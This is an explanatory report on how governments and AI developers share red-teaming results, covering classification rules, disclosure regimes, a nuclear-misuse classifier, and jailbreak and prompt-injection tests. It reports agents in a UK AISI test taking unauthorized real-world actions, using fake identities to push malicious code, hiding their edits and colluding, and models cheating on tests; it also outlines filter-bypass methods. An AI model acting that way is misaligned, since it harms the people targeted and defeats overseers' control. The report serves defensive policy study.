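The Atomic Energy Act has a separate category for nuclear weapons secrets, called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has released. The Energy Department's rules are in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

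Restricted Data is called "born classified" because new information is presumed classified until the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides, whereas other secrets are classified only when an official decides to classify them. It also doesn't become public automatically after a set number of years. The secretary or deputy secretary of energy can even classify information that a private person produced without a government contract. They must then announce the classification in the Federal Register, but can leave out the details.

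The rules treat basic physics, most information about civilian reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons as unclassified by default, so a chatbot can explain fission to a student.

The rule most likely to frustrate AI testers bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret, because confirming it could do more damage than the original publication. A chatbot's private answer may not count as open literature, but confirming it carries the same danger. An engineer reading uncertain text about a weapon doesn't know which parts to believe. If a weapons scientist says that one paragraph is right, the engineer has learned a secret from the scientist.

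The government's power to stop a private person from publishing such information is uncertain. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* notes that a court has tested it only once, without a clear result. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An AI company that published its model's answers about weapons would take a serious legal risk.

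### Originator control

An intelligence agency can also keep control of information after sharing it. Under "originator control" (ORCON), recipients need the agency's permission before passing it on. *Application of Dissemination Controls*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, contains the rules.

Recipients of ORCON (originator-controlled) material may share it within their own organization and with its headquarters, but they need the originating agency's permission to take investigative, operational or legal action based on it. If the NSA gave the Commerce Department an ORCON assessment of a model's hacking ability, Commerce would need the NSA's permission before using it to restrict the model.

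Agencies can apply the marking only to classified intelligence that meets certain criteria, which include assessments of cybersecurity weaknesses. They can't put it on an unclassified CAISI score. The source agency must review a request for wider sharing within three days and should generally decide within seven, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent. It must justify a refusal in writing, and the requesting agency can appeal to the director of national intelligence.

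Some evidence suggests that the ORCON marking slows information sharing. A 2006 NSA newsletter, which The Intercept published in 2018 as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels*, reported that avoiding the marking had increased the distribution of counterterrorism intelligence by 75%. The figure comes from the office that made the change, and it measures how widely reports were distributed, not whether readers acted on them. The NSA also presumably began with reports that were safe to release. Still, such a large increase suggests that people often don't ask for permission, even when they would probably get it.

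The guidance asks agencies to reduce the problem by writing "tearline" reports, which separate what an agency knows from how it found out, so that the first part can go to more people. A red team could put its finding and the recommended precaution above the line and its technique below.

### Developers' confidentiality terms

Confidentiality terms matter most for unreleased models. NIST announced its agreements with developers but didn't publish the texts, so outsiders don't know exactly what CAISI must keep private. Confidentiality terms usually cover a product's design and release plans, and they may also cover test results. For classified cyber tests, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs officials to agree with the developer on nondisclosure requirements.

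American law supports these promises. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. An official who is unsure whether a detail counts as a trade secret therefore has a strong personal reason to withhold it.

The restrictions can bind both companies and governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that companies may not have the authority to reveal on their own what they have shared with governments. A developer might say it can't discuss a CAISI test without CAISI's approval, while CAISI says it can't discuss the developer's model. If neither asks the other, the result stays private, even though both might have agreed to release part of it.

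Companies also want protection when they volunteer information. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, warned that companies would hesitate to report flaws and model behavior to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, if doing so exposed them to lawsuits, antitrust claims or bad publicity.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered some of that protection. It shields companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share signs of cyber threats, and exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until September 2026. It covers methods of defeating a security control, which could include a way around a chatbot's filters. But Congress wrote it for computer break-ins,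 and a cautious company lawyer would want clearer protection.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams needed a simple way to mark messages that were sensitive but not classified. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol for this purpose. The sender chooses one of five labels:

- **Red:** only the people who received the message or attended the meeting.
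- **Amber+Strict:** people in the recipient's organization who need it.
- **Amber:** the same people, and clients of the organization who need it.
- **Green:** the wider security community, but not public channels.
- **Clear:** anyone.

CISA and many companies and foreign governments use the Traffic Light Protocol labels. They suit red-teaming because parts of one result can have different labels. A tester could mark the technique Red for the developer's engineers, the score Amber for other agencies, and a general warning Green.

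The labels have no legal force of their own and don't override freedom-of-information laws. An official who forwards an Amber message too widely may stop receiving messages. That penalty matters in a small community whose members need one another, but it does little to deter someone who needs a secret only once. Labeling AI techniques Green is also risky, since the "community" can include thousands of people at competing companies.

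### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from an American federal agency. The agency can refuse under any of nine exemptions. Those most relevant to AI tests cover classified information, information that another law protects (such as Restricted Data), confidential business information, and internal documents that officials wrote while making a decision.

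The business exemption is broad. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that it applies at least when a company keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's agreement with CAISI probably provides that assurance. But the exemption covers information that an agency gets from outside the government, so it fits a developer's documents better than a score that CAISI's own staff produced. CAISI might have to release the score while withholding the details of the model.

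An agency can also refuse a request by classifying the document after someone asks for it. The 2009 White House order allows this only one document at a time and with a senior official personally involved. The agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is itself secret.

The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GAO because GAO works for Congress. GAO has its own disclosure rules, so a researcher can't use the act to get the prompts GAO withheld from its report on chatbots.

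UK AISI has to follow Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which lets officials refuse outright to release anything that came from GCHQ or that they hold under a legal duty of confidence. When a release could harm commercial interests or relations with other countries, they normally have to weigh that harm against the public interest in releasing the information. If no duty of confidence applies, an official could in principle decide that the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous safeguard failure outweighs the embarrassment to a company.

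### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information they obtain through their work, including trade secrets, source code, and information related to inspections and national security. Regulators must ask only for the data they strictly need, protect it against hackers, and delete it when they no longer need it. The article also applies to information that developers of general-purpose models give the EU AI Office.

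The article doesn't prevent regulators from exchanging information or issuing warnings, including across borders. The Commission and member states can also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under arrangements that adequately protect it.

CAISI and UK AISI are not regulators, so it's unclear whether this provision would let the AI Office send them a developer's confidential test results. The office could instead ask the developer for consent. The EU's treaties also let member states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. French officials who found a dangerous capability could lawfully keep it from the AI Office on those grounds.

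### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers faced a similar problem with software. If they published a flaw at once, criminals could use it before anyone had repaired it, but if they told only the company, the company might do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two.

The finder reports the flaw privately to the company or to a coordinator such as CISA. The company confirms the flaw, prepares a repair (a patch), and releases it with a public notice. The finder can then publish the details. To keep companies from delaying indefinitely, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the VINCE platform, normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero gives companies 90.

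Each public flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. The catalog, which CISA sponsors, held about 327,000 records by April 2026, and more than 500 organizations could assign numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, wanted AI companies to be better represented in the program, mainly because their models now find so many software flaws.

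Coordinated disclosure mostly follows custom, even within Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies thinking of joining the program to consider how it will handle liability and confidentiality.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government may have reason to leave a flaw unrepaired if its spies can use it. The United States decides whether to do so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the rules.

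The process applies when an agency learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other members, including the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the CIA. These members have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about disclosure, a board with members from each agency tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council's staff process. Each year, the board reviews every decision to keep a flaw secret.

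The default is to disclose a flaw, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The agencies consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how useful it is to the government. They can also disclose only part of what they know, for example by telling defenders how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

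The process has a large gap, because a nondisclosure agreement can prevent an agency from disclosing a flaw it learned of under that agreement. The NSA also runs the secretariat and is one of the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy, though it is only one member of the board.

Similar conflicts could arise over AI techniques. For example, the NSA might find a way to make many models ignore their instructions, including one that a hostile army uses to plan its logistics. Telling American developers would let them protect their customers, but the army's supplier would probably hear of it too. The process might cover a technique for hijacking an AI agent, which resembles an ordinary security flaw. It's less clear that it covers a way of getting a chatbot to answer dangerous questions, since that doesn't involve breaking into a computer.

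#### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no company can simply patch them, and users have to move to newer methods. The companies said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

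The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They published the general finding and the remedy but withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They also rescheduled the move of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

This was coordinated disclosure without a patch. Telling everyone what to do also told attackers that there was something to look for. That hint has some value, but the companies could hardly have avoided giving it, because millions of organizations can't replace their cryptography in secret. The government's incentives were mixed, since the NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say whether officials put the weaknesses through the equities process.

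### Where AI flaws differ

Unlike most software flaws, a model's weakness often doesn't come from a specific error that a patch can remove. Developers instead retrain the model or add a filter, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. These changes can also have side effects, as when Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Someone who finds a weakness and waits for a fix before publishing may therefore have to decide how much improvement is enough. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a reader of the published technique could still succeed by trying a few hundred times.

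It's also hard to say where one AI flaw ends and another begins. A CVE number refers to a flaw in particular versions of a product, but a prompting technique might work on five companies' models at different rates, then stop working on two of them after unannounced updates. The finder would have to contact all five companies. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and some of the affected developers may be in China. Conventional software has the same problem when many products share a component, but the finder can at least list the products that contain it.

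Openly released weights are the hardest case for publication deadlines. A software company can push an update to its customers, but nobody can change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a deadline can't get those copies repaired. A warning can still help businesses that use the model add their own filters, but anyone who wants the old version can keep it.

Testing open-weight models before release is especially valuable because the developer can still act on the result. Yet in August 2026 the White House told leading developers that it would exclude these models from its voluntary testing program, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Agencies can still test them once they are public, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit theirs in advance. But American developers that want a warning lose their best chance to get one.

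### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, helped Anthropic without giving it the secrets. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The staff later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

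The NNSA could have sent Anthropic a list of bad answers, but explaining why they were bad might have revealed weapons information. Anthropic couldn't simply hand over its customers' conversations either, because it had to protect their privacy. Anthropic describes how they worked around both problems:

1. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.
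2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes and they repeated the cycle.

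The NNSA and Anthropic exchanged a list of warning signs, some invented prompts, and scores, without sharing the NNSA's weapons knowledge or Anthropic's customer conversations. The NNSA's list was in effect a tearline, a shareable version of classified information, written for a machine.

#### How well it worked

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and didn't flag any of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

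The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless.

A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such prompts would still achieve that about one time in eleven. Small error rates matter because real misuse is rare. If ten of 10,000 conversations that mention nuclear weapons came from people trying to build one, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations would produce about 100 false alarms for every nine or ten real cases.

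Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. These prompts are a better test than the artificial ones because the red-teamers weren't writing them for the classifier, though employees imitating criminals may write differently from real criminals. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

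#### Who else could use it

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported Anthropic's plan to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, so that others could build similar tools with the NNSA. A company that adopts the classifier does not need its own weapons scientists.

A company using the list has to trust the NNSA, because it can't check why a particular sign is on the list or whether an important one is missing. The list also shouldn't be public, because someone who had it could avoid the signs and might guess from them which subjects worry the government most. The classifier helps only where a company controls the service, since a person running an open-weight model at home can leave it out.

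The method should work in other fields where specialists can describe the warning signs without revealing secret information. It would be harder to use for hacking, because security engineers and criminals often ask the same questions.

### What no rule settles

Nearly all the binding rules restrict sharing. Officials can lose their jobs or go to prison for revealing a classified result or a trade secret, but they usually face no penalty for failing to warn a colleague in another agency. The 2009 order tells agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify for it, though they don't face prison for sharing too little.

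Promises to share are weaker. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included red-teaming and sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on all eight commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The scores were based only on what companies had made public by the end of 2024, so a company that shared a lot with the government in private could still score badly. Outsiders could not check what companies shared in private, and there was no penalty for doing nothing.

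A few laws require companies to disclose information, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two that cover safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage severe risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice give their frameworks to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A framework describes what a company intends to do, so even full compliance with these laws wouldn't give another agency a red team's results.

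Several questions remain for officials to answer case by case:

- **Can a tester warn another agency if the developer objects?** The 2009 order allows officials to disclose classified information to people without clearances when there is an imminent threat to life. No comparable public rule covers a developer's confidential information, so the answer depends on the agreement's wording and on what a lawyer thinks "authorized by law" means.
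- **Who tells the other developers?** Each of CAISI's agreements covers one company. CAISI could probably pass on a general warning to competitors, but the first company might object that the warning reveals its weakness.
- **Does the government have to explain itself to a developer?** In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without describing the bypass in its letter. The classification rules say who may receive such an explanation, but they don't give a company the right to one.
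- **Who controls the result of a joint test?** If CAISI and UK AISI test a model together and disagree about publishing, each can follow its own law, and one may publish what the other has promised to withhold.

A model might itself be classified. The Energy Department's rules define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information". If a model could derive a secret step in weapon design from public physics, its files might fit that definition, even though nobody had put the secret in. If they did, the company's engineers would need clearances to work on the model, and if the weights were already public, anyone who had downloaded them would possess classified matter.

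## What does sharing achieve?

Since most of the binding rules restrict sharing, an agency that passes on a red-teaming result needs some benefit to set against the risk. Supporters of sharing make five claims for it:

- Developers fix the flaws that testers report.
- A technique that works on one model reveals weaknesses in others.
- Agencies avoid repeating each other's work.
- Other testers can check a result by reproducing it.
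- Decision-makers learn about risks early.

There is fairly strong evidence that developers fix flaws reported to them and that red-teaming techniques carry over between models. There is much less evidence that sharing saves work, helps reproduce results or gives early warnings, partly because agencies rarely say what they did with another agency's findings.

### Developers fix reported flaws

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems. These accounts remain among the most detailed public descriptions of what happens after a government tester reports a problem.

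#### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the customer on other websites where the customer had logged in.

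At first, CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

If CAISI had stopped a little earlier, it might have told other agencies that ChatGPT Agent had two minor bugs. Recognizing that the bugs were serious required expertise in both ordinary software security and AI models, so an agency with only one of these could have shared a reassuring but wrong finding.

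#### Safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policies, and access to the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

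UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its filters. Some of the flaws were configuration mistakes that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering the filters.

These flaws are hard to rank by seriousness. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers and told them how the safeguards worked, so some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for a criminal to find. Toward the end of testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many alarms in the process. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who set off that many.

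#### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic had both institutes test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses the testers found before and after release. A false statement that a person had already reviewed the material could fool an early version, and Anthropic patched this weakness. Other attacks disguised harmful requests or split them into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved the filters to recognize them better.

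One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that Anthropic's standard methods missed. The company restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. This is more useful than blocking the single example, because an attacker can often get around a patch by changing a few details.

#### How good the evidence is

Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and had reason to present the work as a success. UK AISI and NIST publicly welcomed the accounts, which makes outright errors unlikely. But neither company published how often an attack worked before and after a fix. The ChatGPT Agent case has the strongest evidence because OpenAI reported specific flaws, a measured success rate and the time the fix took, though it doesn't mention CAISI retrying the attack afterwards.

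In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, though this count doesn't show how many were fixed. They also warn that the institute relies on developers' goodwill for access to models, and that this access has been under threat. A developer that ends a tester's access also stops receiving the tester's reports.

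Repairs may also make attacks slower and harder without ending them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice in about six hours. That test didn't cover biological safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the 2025 repairs to them failed.

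All of these fixes followed a report from a government tester to a developer, so they provide little evidence about sharing between agencies. NIST called CAISI's work a partnership with UK AISI, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praised the collaboration. But OpenAI credits CAISI with the agent flaws and UK AISI with the biological ones, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two institutes' discoveries. These accounts don't show whether information from UK AISI ever helped CAISI find a flaw.

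### Techniques carry over to other models

The best evidence for sharing techniques comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. UK AISI and several developers helped design and sponsor it, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Participants tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in emails, code, web pages and other material that the agents would read. The competition lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and covered 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent hide a contract deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. The organizers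 hid the models' names so that participants couldn't target a company whose models they expected to be weak.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably overstate the danger of a single real attack, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly what they were trying to make it do.

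#### What happened when the attacks moved

After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken strong models worked well on weaker ones, but seldom the other way around.

| Model the attacks originally broke | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
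| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, is an especially useful check because nobody had attacked it in the competition. About 16% of the attacks, roughly 430, still worked on it. A tester with the collection could therefore have found hundreds of attacks that worked on a new model without inventing any.

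Sharing also gives small teams, such as an agency with five testers, access to ideas they would be unlikely to have themselves. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest family had 63 versions, which together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, and all of them came from one participant.

The transfer rates may be unreliable. Only 44 of the attacks had broken Claude Opus 4.5, so a success rate of 44% represents about 19 successes, and chance could shift it by ten points or more. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is for attacks found separately.

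Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that almost any competent attack works on weak models, including attacks that beat strong ones. For example, 53% of all the attacks in the collection worked on Qwen3 VL. Under either explanation, the techniques that work on the most robust models are the most useful for an agency to share.

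#### Who received the attacks

Gray Swan and its partners divided the data by audience. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models.

This protects each company's secrets, but it keeps the most useful attacks from the developers that need them most. A company whose model fails often receives a long list of the attacks that broke that model, many of them simple. It does not receive the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, which would have broken its own model between 44% and 81% of the time. The two institutes are among the few organizations that could warn the company, because they hold the full set.

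CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more modest plans. CAISI intended to use the data to improve its own tests and give feedback on the design of future competitions. The paper doesn't mention passing warnings to developers.

The results also give developers unequal reasons to cooperate. The maker of the most robust model could teach its competitors a lot but would learn little from them, since none of Qwen's attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A government might have to offer an incentive, such as more testing for companies that let it share their data.

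The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with both institutes as partners. If the organizers ran the old attacks against new models each time, and success rates fell faster for developers that had received the data, this would be much better evidence for sharing than a single round. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 45% of them succeeded, but ordinary progress in training could explain the improvement.

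### Agencies repeat less work

Sharing clearly saves some work. Once members of the international network had translated the prompts for their multilingual test, nobody had to translate them again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted UK AISI's testing tools, and the institute released more of the software behind its tests in June 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours sharing has saved.

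The institutes have also divided tasks. According to OpenAI, CAISI worked on the agent's security while UK AISI worked on biology. According to UK AISI's list of publications, the two jointly assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The joint assessment suggests that their 2024 agreement was still working.

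Repeating a red team's work can catch flaws the first team missed. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and any one team has a 50% chance of finding it. Two teams working independently will both miss it only a quarter of the time. If the second team starts by reading the first team's notes, it may look in the same places and miss the same things. Agencies that want to check each other's conclusions would do better to exchange notes after each has tested the model, though this is slower and costs more.

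### Testers can reproduce results

The network's arithmetic test is still the clearest public example of one institute's result correcting another's. In it, three institutes compared code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed.

Reproducing an attack is harder than reproducing a score. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when they repeated them on the same model the attacks had originally broken. For the more robust models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. If CAISI sends UK AISI an attack that works 50% of the time, the British testers learn little from a single failure. Five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so they would be a good reason to think that the developer had fixed the problem or that the testers had set something up differently.

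An agency that shares an attack should therefore include its success rate and the number of attempts. This adds one line to a report and could keep the recipient from wrongly announcing that the vulnerability is fixed.

### Decision-makers learn of risks early

In April 2026, UK AISI was the only non-American government body that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, which the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express. Banks and hospitals without access to the model could at least read an independent description of its abilities.

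Testers can also estimate how long defenders have to prepare. UK AISI found that two open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the institute finds in January that a new closed model can break into a certain type of hospital network, the hospitals should expect criminals to have a similar tool, without the developer's safeguards, between May and August. The institute can give this kind of warning by sharing what the model can do, without sharing the technique.

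CAISI also thinks comparisons like the competition's can help organizations choose between models. A government office that wants an agent to handle its email would have good reason to prefer one that attackers hijack in 0.5% of attempts over one they hijack in 8.5%.

Cases of officials acting on another agency's result are much harder to find. The clearest is the June 2026 decision to restrict Anthropic's models, which followed the NSA's check of the Fable bypass. The UK AISI letter behind Andy Burnham's call for international safeguards was about general trends, not the result of a particular test.

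Agencies do much of this work in confidence, so examples may exist that haven't been made public. A weapons scientist who warned CAISI about a model's answer would have little reason to announce it. Still, the case for more staff and money for sharing would be stronger if agencies published even a yearly count of the warnings they received and the actions they took in response.

### UK AISI's testing incident

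Agencies can also share what went wrong in their own tests. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents had attacked real people and organizations during its tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes the incident in detail.

The institute was testing agents built on seven models by having them try to break into two simulated networks. It had given them internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would have, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

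In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts and files.

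On July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being alert.

The test setup was partly to blame. Some of the agents' instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. UK AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

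#### Who learned what, and when

UK AISI told GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also notified other people affected, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, and planned a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then published its report about a week after the alarm.

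OpenAI and Anthropic had run into similar trouble. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its agents had exploited weaknesses in a test environment to get a test's answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. On July 30, two days after UK AISI's alarm, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 runs.

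Three organizations had made related discoveries within weeks of each other. If they had shared their near misses earlier, one of them might have cut off internet access sooner. But UK AISI also had its own warnings. On July 21, days before the incident began, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyberattack tests. It later wrote that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough. Agencies can be slow to act on their own findings, and they will probably be slower to act on findings that others share with them.

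#### The pause and the lessons

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On October 1 it announced that it could resume most of its testing, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had made three changes:

- It restricted the agents' internet access more tightly.
- It monitored tests as they ran, so that it could flag or block an agent's actions at once.
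- It reconsidered the design of its tests and the systems they run on.

The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. This is one of the few public examples of one agency helping another change how it tests, although UK AISI's announcement gives few details of what the Centre did. UK AISI wrote that it hoped publishing the lessons would help others doing similar work.

Several practices in the October 16 guidance from CAISI, the NSA and CISA on agents that break their limits resemble the British lessons, but it's uncertain whether those lessons influenced it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should limit agents to an approved list of network connections, route those connections through a monitored gateway, and restart tests only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

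The resemblance doesn't prove that the Americans used the British report. They could have drawn the same lessons from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and NIST traced the practices to its existing guidance and the White House's 2025 AI plan. The coverage doesn't mention UK AISI. No other government's testers appear to have said publicly that they changed their methods because of what happened in London.

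The American guidance could spread such lessons faster, because it calls for operators to report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Near misses are often easier to discuss than accidents, since nobody has been hurt and there is less to sue over. But reporting is voluntary, and a company that reports a near miss gives officials a reason to look more closely at its work.

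### The experts' ranking

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts through interviews and a workshop. The experts ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

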